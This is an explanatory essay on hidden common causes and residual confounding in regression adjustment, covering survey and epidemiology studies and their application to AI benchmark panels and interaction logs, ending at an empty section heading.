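# Hidden common causes and adjusted correlations in the evaluation of AI systems

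## Regression adjustment and hidden common causes

Regression adjustment estimates how strongly two variables are associated while holding other variables constant. Epidemiologists, psychologists and economists rely on it when they cannot run an experiment, and people who evaluate AI systems now use it too. It can remove the influence of a shared cause only if the analyst has measured that cause well. Otherwise, the two variables can remain associated after adjustment even if neither affects the other. Press (2025), in *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, demonstrated this long-standing problem with answers from a US survey on drug use and with a simulation in which a single unmeasured variable influenced all the others.

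### Ice cream and swimming pools

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulates the number of ice cream cones sold and the number of deaths in swimming pools in a city on each of 120 summer days. The two have a correlation of 0.49. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two variables rise and fall together. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. The square of the correlation is the share of one variable's variance (its spread around the average) that the other accounts for, here about a quarter.

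Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because people buy more ice cream and swim more on hot days. Temperature is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them associated. The association between ice cream sales and drownings is spurious, meaning that neither affects the other.

The usual remedy is to add temperature to a regression, a formula fitted to data that predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables. A covariate is a measured variable that the analyst adds to the formula to hold its influence constant. *Why "controlling for a variable" doesn't (usually) work* (2022), a post on the blog Dynomight, shows how much a covariate can change the result, using a toy dataset of five people. Body weight falls by 4.5 kilograms for each daily drink when drinks are the only predictor, but rises by 0.3 kilograms per drink once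 calories eaten are added as a covariate, because the people in this dataset who drink less tend to eat more. The analyst chooses the covariates, but whether something is a confounder depends on what causes what in the world, and a confounder may be missing from the data.

A partial correlation puts the adjusted result back on the scale from −1 to 1. To compute it, we fit a line that predicts ice cream sales from temperature and record how far each day's sales were above or below the prediction. We do the same for deaths, then correlate the two sets of differences. With recorded temperature as the covariate, Westfall and Yarkoni get −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

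If the analyst has no thermometer, only people's ratings of how hot the day felt on a seven-point scale, then temperature is a latent factor, a variable that nobody measures directly and that can be inferred only from the measured variables it influences. The heat rating is a proxy, an imperfect measure of the latent factor. A proxy's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the latent factor. Westfall and Yarkoni set the heat rating's reliability at 0.40, which is ordinary for a single questionnaire item in psychology. Adding six such items together would give a reliability of about 0.8, which psychologists conventionally accept.

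Adjusting for the ratings lowers the correlation only from 0.49 to 0.33. With 120 days of data, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a partial correlation that large (p < 0.001), so an analyst who followed the usual rules would report that ice cream sales predict drownings "controlling for heat". Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found the spurious partial correlation in 92% of the datasets.

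The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Call the correlation between a measured variable and the latent factor behind it that variable's loading. If temperature is the only thing that connects sales and deaths, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose each has a loading of 0.7, which reproduces the raw figure: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Write *a* for the correlation of sales with deaths, *b* for that of sales with the covariate and *c* for that of deaths with the covariate. The partial correlation is then

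(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

With temperature itself as the covariate, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0. With the heat rating instead, the numerator stays above zero. Reliability is the square of the loading, so the rating has a loading of √0.40, or about 0.63, and correlates at 0.7 × 0.63 = 0.44 with both sales and deaths. The numerator is then 0.49 − 0.196 = 0.294, the denominator is 0.804, and the partial correlation is 0.37. The result from a single batch of 120 days will differ from this by chance, and 0.33 is well within range. Adjusting for the rating removes only 40% of the association due to temperature from the numerator, a share equal to the rating's reliability.

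Residual confounding is the part of a confounder's influence that remains after adjustment. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for epidemiologists, uses the term both for confounders missing from the data and for those measured or modelled badly. Residual confounding appears in real data as well as simulated data. In *Dangers of residual confounding*, any two of cognitive ability, socioeconomic background and education stay positively associated after adjustment for the third. Error in measuring the covariate is a more likely explanation than discrimination, because the pattern appears whichever of the three is the covariate. Someone who looked only at background and education, adjusting for ability, might infer discrimination.

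### Benchmarks, model panels and interaction logs

Much of what people want to know about an AI system is latent, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. People use benchmarks to measure it indirectly. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them, and it stands for some latent ability or tendency. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as an example. The tasks are grade-school mathematics word problems, the score is the number of answers that exactly match the correct one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

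So a benchmark score is a proxy. In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) remarks that users care whether a system can do mathematics and hardly at all about its score on a particular test. Kearns writes the relation between ability and score as *x* = *Lf* + *e*, the form psychologists use for questionnaires. The observed scores *x* are the latent factors *f* multiplied by a table of coefficients *L*, plus error *e*. With standardised scores and a single factor, the entries of *L* are the loadings from the ice cream example.

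Adjusted claims about AI rely mostly on two kinds of data. One is the model panel, which has one row per AI model and one column per score. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues built a panel from capability and safety benchmarks, reduced the capability columns to one score per model, and correlated that score with each safety benchmark. A high correlation suggests that a supposed safety benchmark mostly measures general capability.

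In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and then adjusted for capability. Their covariate was a capability composite, the average of a model's standardised scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They applied the leftovers procedure to ranks instead of scores. They replaced every score with the model's rank, regressed the two variables of interest on the capability rank, and correlated the residuals.

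Panels are small because each row is a whole AI model. Kearns describes published panels of 29 and 77 models, and an unusually large one of 591, which researchers obtained by removing redundant entries from a public leaderboard of 3,862. The models in a panel also tend to be related. For example, six of the 22 models in Wang and colleagues' panel came from OpenAI.

The other kind of data is the interaction log, with one row per conversation, answer or vote. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 US volunteers. They wrote more than 1.1 million prompts, which the study's software divided into about 395,000 conversations, roughly 150 per person. Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models and pick the better one, logs votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted these votes for the length and formatting of the answers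 in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, and the ranking of the models changed. When Arena made a similar adjustment for the emotional tone of answers, it warned that unobserved confounders might remain.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses a message-level regression to test whether a given behaviour in a message is associated with a longer remaining conversation. The regression adjusts for how far through the conversation the message comes, but not for the user's state of mind, which might well affect both the behaviour and the remaining length.

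A larger sample reduces the role of chance but not residual confounding. Chance alone can produce a sizeable correlation in a panel of twenty models, but is much less likely to do so in a log of several hundred thousand rows. With the loadings assumed above, a million days of heat ratings would still give a correlation of 0.37 between ice cream and drowning, though the estimate would be more precise.

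### What the claims say, and who might act on them

Panels and logs can both lead to a claim of the form "models with more of trait X show more of outcome Y, controlling for capability". For example, X might be a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and Y might be success at ordinary customer-service tasks. The logic is the same for a log, but the rows are conversations or answers, and the covariates may be length or position instead of capability.

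Wang and colleagues consider a developer who may compare candidate models for an agent on a single safety score. Researchers want to know whether a safety benchmark measures anything beyond the general improvement of models. Benchmarks also matter to regulators because the European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" and lists benchmarks among the tools for identifying them. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) proposes exempting most models below a capability threshold from extensive further safety testing, unless they show warning signs of manipulation or loss of control or are meant for sensitive uses. This rule relies on an association, across models, between capability and the potential for widespread harm.

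Press does not discuss AI, so applying the argument to it is an inference. Suppose that some general ability, which nobody measures directly, raises a model's scores on many tests, including X and Y. The composite in the regression is a proxy for that ability, like the heat ratings in the ice cream example. Unless the composite's reliability is 1, part of the association that the ability creates between X and Y will remain after adjustment. There is reason to expect a reliability below 1, because MMLU and GPQA, as Wang and colleagues point out, measure static knowledge and leave out tool use and planning. How much of the association remains is an empirical question. It depends on the composite and on the loadings of X and Y, and if either loading is close to zero, the ability creates almost no association to adjust for.

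How much harm a hidden common cause does depends on how readers interpret the claim. It can mean that X helps to predict Y, or that changing X would change Y. The second is the usual sense of "cause" in epidemiology. As Igelström and colleagues put it, the expected outcome would have been different had the exposure been different. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, observes that researchers commonly conflate prediction and explanation. Cautious wording doesn't prevent this confusion. Dynomight complains of papers that avoid the word "cause" but use "associated" or "risk factor" as though they meant the same thing.

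The two meanings differ in the ice cream example. A pool manager who had only the heat ratings would forecast deaths better by also looking at ice cream sales, because sales are a second rough measure of temperature, but closing the ice cream stands would not prevent any deaths. For a manager who had the actual temperature, the sales would not improve the forecast.

The regression gives the same number whether it is used to predict Y or to justify an intervention. A developer choosing among finished models, like the pool manager, needs only a prediction, so an association that is still confounded after adjustment may be good enough if the candidates resemble the models in the panel. A developer who trains a model to refuse more requests and expects Y to change as a result is relying on the causal interpretation, as is a regulator who requires that training.

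Better measurement alone would not be enough, because different causal relationships can produce the same adjusted figures. In another of Dynomight's examples, drinking and weight are associated, but the association vanishes after adjustment for food. Eating more might make people both drink more and weigh more, or drinking might make people eat more and therefore gain weight. The survey data would look the same in both cases, but making people drink more would raise their weight only in the second.

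People who accept all of this still disagree about how far to trust an adjusted association. Press thinks that measuring small associations among many interrelated confounders is fraught even after extensive adjustment, and advises great caution. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, would still adjust but would choose the covariates carefully, including known causes of the exposure or the outcome and proxies for unmeasured common causes. Westfall and Yarkoni, who calculated how often ordinary regression produces false positives, would include the hidden factor and the error in its proxies in the statistical model. Dynomight would run an experiment wherever possible, changing X at random so that no hidden factor determines who gets more of it.

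## The case that adjustment cannot be trusted

Press came to the subject through alcohol and cancer. In January 2025 the US Surgeon General published an advisory on alcohol as a preventable cause of cancer. It cited a rise of about 10% in a woman's risk of breast cancer for roughly one additional drink a day. One of the largest studies behind the advisory examined 26 types of cancer in 226,162 people in Australia. It found that seven had a statistically significant association with drinking after adjustment for smoking, income, education, body mass index, exercise and many other factors.

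Press accepts that alcohol causes cancer. The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, a carcinogen, and the evidence for that does not depend on surveys. But he doubts that surveys can measure the size of the risk for each type of cancer when so many of the variables involved are related in ways that nobody has worked out. A modest amount of residual confounding could create or double a risk as small as 10%.

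### Alcohol and inhalants

Press tests the method by following standard procedure to try to prove a hypothesis that is almost certainly false. The hypothesis is that drinking alcohol directly leads people to inhale substances such as glue, gasoline or spray paint to get high. The paper's fictitious investigator finds this just about conceivable because people might use inhalants when drunk, or because the fumes from alcoholic drinks might somehow prepare the brain for other fumes.

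The data come from the 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a US government survey whose public file has 56,705 respondents and 2,636 columns. The predictor is the number of days a person drank alcohol in the past 12 months. The investigator prefers days to drinks because people probably report days more accurately. The outcomes are the answers to eleven questions about whether the person had ever inhaled a particular substance to get high. The substances include amyl nitrite ("poppers"), nitrous oxide, correction fluid, felt-tip markers and compressed air for cleaning keyboards.

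Because the answers are yes or no, Press uses logistic regression. Like ordinary regression, it adds up weighted variables, but the sum predicts the log-odds of a yes, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a yes to the probability of a no. A variable's weight, or coefficient, is how much the log-odds change when that variable rises by one unit and the covariates stay the same. Press reports the results as relative risks. A relative risk of 10% means that people who drink one day a week are 10% more likely to have used the inhalant than otherwise similar people who do not drink.

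The first batch of covariates describes people's circumstances and health: sex, age, family income, education, government assistance, health insurance, household size, urban or rural residence, self-rated health and body mass index. Press also mentions race, marital status and employment, but they are not in his table of the variables used.

With these covariates held constant, drinking is significantly associated with all eleven inhalants. The relative risks range from about 9% for felt-tip markers to about 23% for lighter gases such as butane. The difference between markers and butane is also too large to attribute to chance, so the investigator could theorise about why alcohol would promote one more than the other.

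A sceptic might object that income and household size are poor measures of whether someone is a thrill-seeker or prone to addiction. So Press adds two variables on marijuana: whether the person has ever used it and on how many days in the past year. Every relative risk falls, roughly in proportion, and four of the eleven lose statistical significance. Press then adds seven hallucinogens, including LSD, ketamine and ecstasy. The estimates fall a little further, and three more inhalants lose significance. When Press adds the last two covariates, which concern cigarettes, lighter gas also loses significance. It had the strongest association at the start, but its estimate is imprecise, partly because few people have ever used it.

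Three inhalants remain: spray paint, amyl nitrite and nitrous oxide. The regression now has 21 covariates, and Press could find no other plausible ones in the survey. An investigator who followed the usual rules would report that drinking is directly associated with the use of these three, beyond what background, health or other drugs can explain.

If the survey had not asked about marijuana, hallucinogens and cigarettes, the same investigator would have reported all eleven. Each new batch of covariates lowered the estimates, and nothing in the data shows when no confounding is left. Researchers sometimes add covariates one at a time and are reassured when the estimate stops changing. Press doubts that they learn much from this, because an estimate can stop changing either because it has reached the true value or because the survey omits an important hidden cause and the remaining questions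 provide no more information about it.

Independent evidence supports a trait of the kind Press has in mind. *Generalized genetic liability to substance use disorders* (Miller, Bogdan and colleagues, 2024), a review of twin and genome studies, describes an inherited vulnerability common to disorders involving alcohol, tobacco, cannabis and opioids. In one large US survey it cites, people with a disorder involving one illicit drug were 4.0 times as likely as others to have had an alcohol use disorder. These findings are consistent with such a trait, but they concern disorders, whereas the national survey asked about use, which in most people never becomes a disorder. The review also reports that the single-factor genetic model stopped fitting well once researchers added measures of mere use. One trait may therefore not be enough to explain who drinks and who has tried poppers.

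Another gap in the survey study, which Press acknowledges in passing, is that nobody knows for certain that the hypothesis is false. He calls the associations spurious "with near certainty", and the timing of the questions supports him, since many respondents must have tried an inhalant years before the 12 months of drinking that the survey recorded. But the falling estimates alone do not prove confounding. If drinking led some people to marijuana and marijuana led them to inhalants, adjusting for marijuana would also lower the estimates, by removing part of a real effect.

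According to *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, which Press cites, researchers may write "we controlled for" a variable when they did not. The fictitious investigator in Press's example makes none of the usual mistakes and adjusts extensively, but still finds three associations that hardly anyone would believe.

### One hidden variable behind every answer

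Whoever writes a simulation chooses the true effect, and so knows it. Press sets the effect to zero and builds the simplest population in which all the variables are still correlated with each other.

Each simulated person has a hidden value, either +1 or −1 with equal chance, and answers a series of yes/no questions. Each answer agrees with the hidden value (yes for +1, no for −1) with probability *p*, which is the same for every question and greater than one half. The answers are otherwise random, and no answer influences any other.

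How strongly do two answers correlate? Score a yes as +1 and a no as −1, and multiply an answer by the hidden value. The product is +1 when the two agree, which happens with probability *p*, and −1 when they do not, so its average is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. That average is the answer's loading and, as with ice cream and drownings, the correlation is the product of the two loadings:

*r* = (2*p* − 1)².

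At *p* = 0.75, each loading is 0.5 and *r* is 0.25. In this model, *r* is also each answer's reliability as a proxy for the hidden value. Press plots cases with *r* between 0.01 and 0.15, so any one of his covariates is a far worse proxy than Westfall and Yarkoni's heat rating, which had a reliability of 0.40.

The analyst now picks one answer as the outcome, called inhalant use, and another as the predictor, called alcohol use, and treats some of the rest as covariates. Which answer gets which name makes no difference to the simulation. Press thinks the same is true of real studies, because a regression treats the predictor and the covariates the same way, and only the investigator's choice makes one of them the supposed cause. If all of them are rough measures of the same hidden trait, the regression gives each of them, including the predictor, some weight in predicting the outcome. Press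 sees no reason to think that a nonlinear regression would behave very differently.

Let *k* be the number of variables the regression uses to predict the outcome, meaning the predictor plus the covariates. Press generated 500 datasets of 10,000 people, fitted a logistic regression to each, averaged the coefficients, and looked by trial and error for a simple formula that matched them. He settled on

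spurious coefficient ≈ 3*r*/*k*.

The spurious coefficient shrinks as covariates are added but never reaches zero. With *r* = 0.15 and eight covariates, *k* is 9 and the coefficient is 0.05. Press also gives a formula for the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, which is about 0.018 for 50,000 people. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.015 to 0.085. Because the interval excludes zero, the analyst would report a significant association.

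At *r* = 0.01 the coefficient with eight covariates is only 0.003, which is too small to distinguish from chance error in a sample of 50,000. By Press's two formulas, even this association would be significant in a survey of a little over five million people.

Press's plot of a range of such cases looks much like the chart of cancer risks from the Australian study. It shows positive associations of different sizes, some clearly above zero and others not, and a reader would naturally try to explain why one is larger than another. In the simulation, the cases differ only in how strongly the answers correlate and how many covariates the analyst included.

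Press also ran a version with a real effect, in which a yes on the predictor adds 0.10 to the log-odds of the outcome, on top of the hidden value's effect. The estimates all rise by roughly 0.10, as they should, but they still include the spurious part. With *r* = 0.15 and a single covariate, the spurious part is 0.225 by the formula, so an analyst would estimate an effect of about 0.325 when the true effect is 0.10. The analyst would be right that there is an effect but would overestimate its size by a factor of about three, and the size of the effect is what Press set out to question in the alcohol advisory.

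The simulation is deliberately extreme. Press writes that he "purposely constructed clean examples of pure confounding", and he warns against matching particular lines of the simulation to particular inhalants, because many observed and hidden causes lie behind real survey answers. The simulation shows that a coefficient can remain significant after adjustment when there is no effect, but not how often this happens in published research. Press describes his call for caution as unsurprising.

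### The missing constant

We can check the formula 3*r*/*k* against a small case that is easy to work out exactly. If *p* = 0.75 and there is one covariate, then *r* = 0.25 and *k* = 2, so the formula gives 3 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.375.

Someone whose hidden value is +1 answers yes to both the predictor and the covariate with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and someone whose hidden value is −1 does so with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The first figure is nine times the second, so nine in ten of the people who answer yes to both have the hidden value +1. The probability that someone in this group also answers yes to the outcome is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. For people with one yes and one no, the two answers cancel and the probability is 0.5. For people with two noes, it is 0.3 by symmetry.

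The log-odds of these probabilities are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, 0 and −0.85, so each yes adds 0.85. A logistic regression with an intercept of −0.85 and a coefficient of 0.85 on each variable fits them exactly. The spurious coefficient here is therefore 0.85, more than twice the value the formula gives.

The most likely explanation is a missing intercept, or constant, which is the log-odds the regression predicts for a person who scores zero on every variable. Press's equation for the model includes an intercept, but the line of code printed in his paper appears to leave it out. That line passes the outcome and the *k* predicting columns to a logistic regression function in statsmodels, a Python statistics package. According to the statsmodels documentation, this function includes no intercept by default, and the user should add one.

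Without a constant, the regression has to predict log-odds of zero, a probability of 0.5, for everyone who answered no to both questions. The true probability is 0.3, but no coefficient can correct the prediction, because both coefficients are multiplied by zero. They can only fit the other two groups, which need different coefficients. Predicting 0.7 for people with two yeses takes a coefficient of 0.42 for each variable, while predicting 0.5 for people with one yes takes a coefficient of 0.

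The best compromise is the coefficient at which the average prediction for people who said yes to the predictor equals the share of them who said yes to the outcome. Of these people, 62.5% also said yes to the covariate, so that share is 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.625. A coefficient of 0.316 predicts 0.653 for those who said yes to both the predictor and the covariate and 0.578 for those who said yes only to the predictor, and the weighted average of these predictions is also 0.625. The spurious coefficient is therefore about 0.32 when the model is fitted without a constant, which is close to the formula's 0.375 and far from 0.85.

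One match could be a coincidence. The same arithmetic with no covariates and with two gives the following coefficients, all at *p* = 0.75.

| Covariates | Fitted with a constant | Fitted without a constant | Press's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| One | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.375 |
| Two | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

With no covariates, the formula falls about midway between the two fits, but with one or two it is close to the fit without a constant. For weak correlations, the coefficient without a constant is roughly 4*r*/(*k* + 1), and 3*r*/*k* stays within about 17% of that over the numbers of covariates that Press plots. This is what one would expect if he ran the code as printed and then looked for a simple curve to fit the results.

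If the formula does contain a slip, it understates the problem Press warns about. A proper fit would give a larger spurious coefficient, which would also decline more slowly as covariates are added.

A smaller point in the opposite direction is that Press plots the simulated coefficients as though they were relative risks, a good approximation only for rare outcomes. A coefficient of 0.10 means a rise of about 10% in an outcome that 2% of people report, but only 5% in one that half of them report, and half of all answers in the simulation are yes. The formula still fails in the worked example, where a yes on the predictor goes with a relative rise in the outcome of 40% (from 0.5 to 0.7) among people who said yes to the covariate and 67% (from 0.3 to 0.5) among those who said no.

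Press says that he used the same code for the survey, so the relative risks for the eleven inhalants may have the same fault. But his list of survey variables marks sex as a category for the software to split into columns, one for each answer. The columns for men and women always add up to one, so if both went into the regression, together they would serve as a constant. Even if the constant was missing, the simulation doesn't show the direction of the error, because the survey variables have different scales and most people have never tried an inhalant. The survey file is public, so anyone could check by rerunning the regressions with a constant.

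### Older simulations and a vitamin that did not work

Epidemiologists had made the general argument in other ways well before Press, so it does not depend on Press's formula. In *The impact of residual and unmeasured confounding in epidemiologic studies*, Fewell, Davey Smith and Sterne (2007) simulated an exposure with no effect on the outcome and either two or four confounders, all normally distributed. They then used logistic regression to estimate the exposure's effect, with some confounders measured with error and others omitted. When the confounders were uncorrelated, the bias grew as more of the confounding went unmeasured or badly measured, but the pattern was less regular when they were correlated. They concluded that residual and unmeasured confounding alone, under plausible assumptions, can produce effects as large as those that epidemiologists frequently report.

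A more elaborate simulation gives the analyst a better chance than Press does. In *An Investigation of the Significance of Residual Confounding Effect*, Liang, Zhao and Lee (2014) generated 100 correlated variables for 50,000 simulated people, and repeated this 500 times. Each time, randomly selected variables were grouped into combinations, and a person fell ill when every variable in at least one combination exceeded its own threshold. One variable, the exposure, was never in any combination and so never caused the illness. The analyst knew which variables were causes and adjusted for all of them, but saw only whether each was above or below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the real thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 0.9.

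That crudeness was enough to give the harmless exposure a significant association with the illness in 386 of the 500 repetitions, or 77%. The figure rose to 97% when the analyst adjusted for only some of the true causes and for some variables that were not causes.

In the first of the 500 repetitions, 89.0 per 1,000 exposed people and 20.2 per 1,000 unexposed people fell ill, so the exposed were 4.4 times as likely to fall ill. After adjustment for all ten true causes, the odds of illness were 1.31 times as high in the exposed, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.17 to 1.48. Adjustment had removed most of the spurious association, but the remainder was still far larger than chance would produce. With the partly wrong set of covariates, the odds ratio was 1.71.

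The 77% figure depends on the sample size and on how Liang and colleagues set up the causes, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate in medical journals. The coefficient sizes are perhaps more useful. The median significant coefficient was 0.18 for the harmless exposure and 0.42 for the true causes, which corresponds to odds about 20% and 50% higher. A reader who gave large associations more weight than small ones would have done better than one who looked only at significance, though some coefficients for the harmless exposure were as large as some for the true causes.

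All of these simulations assume that the variables in a dataset are correlated. Davey Smith, Lawlor and colleagues (2007), in *Clustered Environments and Randomized Genes*, checked how far this holds in a study of 4,286 British women aged 60 to 79. They computed the age-adjusted correlation between every pair of 96 characteristics, covering behaviour, social position and physiology. Of the 4,560 pairs, 45% were significantly correlated at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. The significant correlations were mostly weak, with a median size of 0.08, which is within the range of 0.01 to 0.15 that Press chose for his plots. Many separate causes could produce this pattern, so it does not show that a single hidden variable is responsible.

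Correlations as small as 0.08 may seriously distort adjusted results, as studies of vitamin C suggest. In a large cohort study, people in the top fifth for vitamin C had 52% lower mortality than those in the bottom fifth, after adjustment for age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and several other factors. But in a randomised trial, giving people vitamins did not change mortality (relative risk 1.00, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.06).

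A single hidden confounder could hardly account for the gap. In an example from *Sensitivity analysis for the effects of multiple unmeasured confounders* (Groenwold, Sterne and colleagues, 2016), a quarter of the population would need to have a characteristic that multiplied the odds of death by seven and cut the odds of a high vitamin C level to a fifth. Researchers would presumably have noticed such a characteristic. They usually test a result against hidden confounding by imagining one such variable, finding that it would have to be implausibly strong, and concluding that the result is safe.

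Groenwold and colleagues tried many weak confounders instead. They simulated 200,000 people with characteristics modelled on those of the British women, gave vitamin C no effect on mortality, and adjusted for 28 measured covariates. They could reproduce an association as strong as the cohort study's with 100 unmeasured confounders that each changed the odds of high vitamin C and the odds of death by only about 5%. With 50 confounders, each had to change the odds by about 10%, and with 25, by about 18%. Diet, income, housing, exercise and related factors could plausibly include many influences that small.

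Groenwold and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is a worst case in one respect, because every hidden confounder biased the result in the same direction. In reality, some would bias it the other way and partly cancel the rest. The gap may also have causes other than confounding, since the trial tested supplements that people began taking, while the cohort study measured the vitamin in people's blood.

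Groenwold and colleagues also found that adjusting for the 28 measured covariates removed part of the bias from unmeasured confounders when those confounders were correlated with the covariates, but none of it when they were independent. They consider the correlated case more realistic because almost everything in surveys of people is correlated with everything else. Press is pessimistic for the same reason, but this finding counts against the bleakest reading of that argument.

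## The case for adjustment

Adjusting for correlated covariates helps because each one carries information about the hidden cause. If a single hidden factor produces all the correlations in a dataset, we can calculate how much adjustment reduces the confounding with a little algebra.

### What each covariate removes

Suppose, as in Press's simulation, that every pair of variables has the same correlation *r*. We can put *r* in place of all three correlations in the formula for a partial correlation from the ice cream example. With one covariate, the supposed cause and the outcome then have a partial correlation of

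(*r* − *r*²) / (1 − *r*²) = *r* / (1 + *r*).

By symmetry, any other two variables have the same partial correlation. To add a second covariate, we therefore use the formula again with *r*/(1 + *r*) in place of *r*, which gives *r*/(1 + 2*r*). The reciprocals show the pattern: 1/*r*, then 1/*r* + 1, then 1/*r* + 2. Each covariate adds exactly one, so after *m* covariates the partial correlation is

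*r* / (1 + *mr*).

Its reciprocal is greater than *m*, so the partial correlation is always below 1/*m*, however strong the hidden factor.

| Correlation between any two variables | Covariates | Partial correlation | Share of the correlation left | Sample at which it becomes significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.0093 | 93% | about 45,000 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.083 | 33% | about 560 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.16 | 21% | about 160 |

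Adjustment removes the largest share of the confounding when the confounding is strong. When *r* is 0.01, the confounding is small to begin with, and eight covariates remove hardly any of it. (Press's fitted formula, 3*r*/*k*, falls to a ninth of its starting value over the same eight covariates.) The last column gives the sample size at which a partial correlation of that size would reach the usual threshold, *p* = 0.05. In a large dataset, the formula therefore does not protect an analyst who looks only at *p*-values.

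Adjustment is more useful when the analyst looks at the size of the association. With eight covariates, a hidden factor of this kind cannot leave a partial correlation above 0.125. If the analyst finds 0.3, either something else connects the two variables or the covariates are worse proxies for the factor than the two variables are. The second possibility is common, but the formula above excludes it by assuming that every pair of variables has the same correlation.

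### Good proxies and poor ones

To allow for it, let each covariate be a proxy with reliability *q*, and let its error be independent of everything else. When *m* such proxies are averaged, the part due to the factor stays at *q* while the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to (1 − *q*)/*m*. The share of the factor's own variance that the average fails to capture is then

*v* = (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + *mq*).

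The analyst doesn't need to average the proxies, because a regression gives equally good proxies equal weight. The heat ratings each had a reliability of 0.40, so adjusting for one leaves 60% of the variance in temperature unexplained, and adjusting for six leaves 20%.

Now take a trait with loading *a* on the factor and an outcome with loading *b*, neither of which affects the other. Before adjustment, their correlation is *ab*. Adjustment leaves a share *v* of the factor's variance, so it reduces what the two have in common to *abv*. It also reduces the variance of the trait itself, from 1 to 1 − *a*²(1 − *v*), and that of the outcome in the same way. The spurious partial correlation is therefore

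*abv* / √((1 − *a*²(1 − *v*))(1 − *b*²(1 − *v*))).

If *q*, *a*² and *b*² all equal *r*, this simplifies to *r*/(1 + *mr*), as it should.

Adjusting for five proxies, each with a reliability of 0.75, works very well. It leaves 0.25/4, or 6.25%, of the factor's variance unaccounted for. If the trait and the outcome both have loadings of 0.6 on the factor, adjustment reduces their correlation from 0.36 to 0.0225/0.6625, or about 0.03. It would take more than 3,000 rows of data to distinguish that from zero.

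Twenty proxies with a reliability of 0.1 leave 31% of the factor's variance unexplained, although a paper that listed twenty covariates might look more careful than one that listed five. If the trait and the outcome each have a loading of 0.9 on the factor, adjustment lowers their correlation only from 0.81 to 0.57. The 1/*m* ceiling would have been 0.05.

Both the proxies and the loadings differ between these examples. The table separates their effects.

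| Covariates | Factor's variance left | Partial correlation, loadings of 0.6 | Partial correlation, loadings of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Five with reliability 0.75 | 6% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Twenty with reliability 0.1 | 31% | 0.15 | 0.57 |

High loadings are a problem even with good proxies. A variable with a loading of 0.9 is mostly the factor, so any part of the factor that adjustment fails to remove makes up much of what is left of the variable. Weak proxies help far less than good ones, and it would take 135 proxies with a reliability of 0.1 to match the five with a reliability of 0.75.

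### What more covariates cannot remove

So far, adding proxies could bring *v* as close to zero as we liked. That is no longer true if there is a second hidden factor that the covariates do not measure. In the example with five good proxies and loadings of 0.6, if the trait and the outcome also both have loadings of 0.5 on another factor, unrelated to the first, their raw correlation is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. Adjustment still removes nearly all of the first factor's contribution but none of the 0.25, so the partial correlation is 0.2725/0.6625 = 0.41.

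Measuring the first factor better would hardly help. With a perfect measure, the partial correlation would be 0.25/0.64, or 0.39. An analyst who kept adding proxies for the first factor would see the estimate settle at 0.39, which is the false reassurance that Press warns about.

The signs of partial correlations sometimes show that one factor is not enough. If one factor produces all the correlations and every loading is positive, every partial correlation must be positive too. Salgueiro, Smith and McDonald (2007), in *The manifest association structure of the single-factor model*, describe the patterns of positive and negative partial correlations that no single factor can produce. An analyst who finds one of these patterns knows that a single factor cannot explain all the correlations. Finding none of them proves little, because the second factor in the example just given leaves a positive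 partial correlation, as a single factor would.

Errors that correlate with each other cause a different difficulty. People who answer every question in the same bad mood make the same error many times over, and so might AI models on benchmarks that all use multiple-choice questions, if some models are simply better at multiple choice. Averaging does not cancel an error that the proxies have in common. If any two errors correlate at *c*, the variance of the average error falls towards (1 − *q*)*c* instead of zero, and the share of the factor's variance left over cannot fall below

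(1 − *q*)*c* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*).

With a reliability of 0.5 and an error correlation of 0.2, this floor is 0.1/0.6, or 17%. Five proxies with independent errors would leave the same 17% as an unlimited number of these proxies. The spurious partial correlation between a trait and an outcome would be at least 0.42 if both had loadings of 0.9, and at least 0.09 if both had loadings of 0.6.

An analyst can calculate how strongly the covariates correlate, but two proxies for the hidden factor could correlate because of that factor or because of a shared error. The number of covariates in a regression is therefore a poor guide on its own to how much confounding is left.

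### Estimating the hidden factor from its traces

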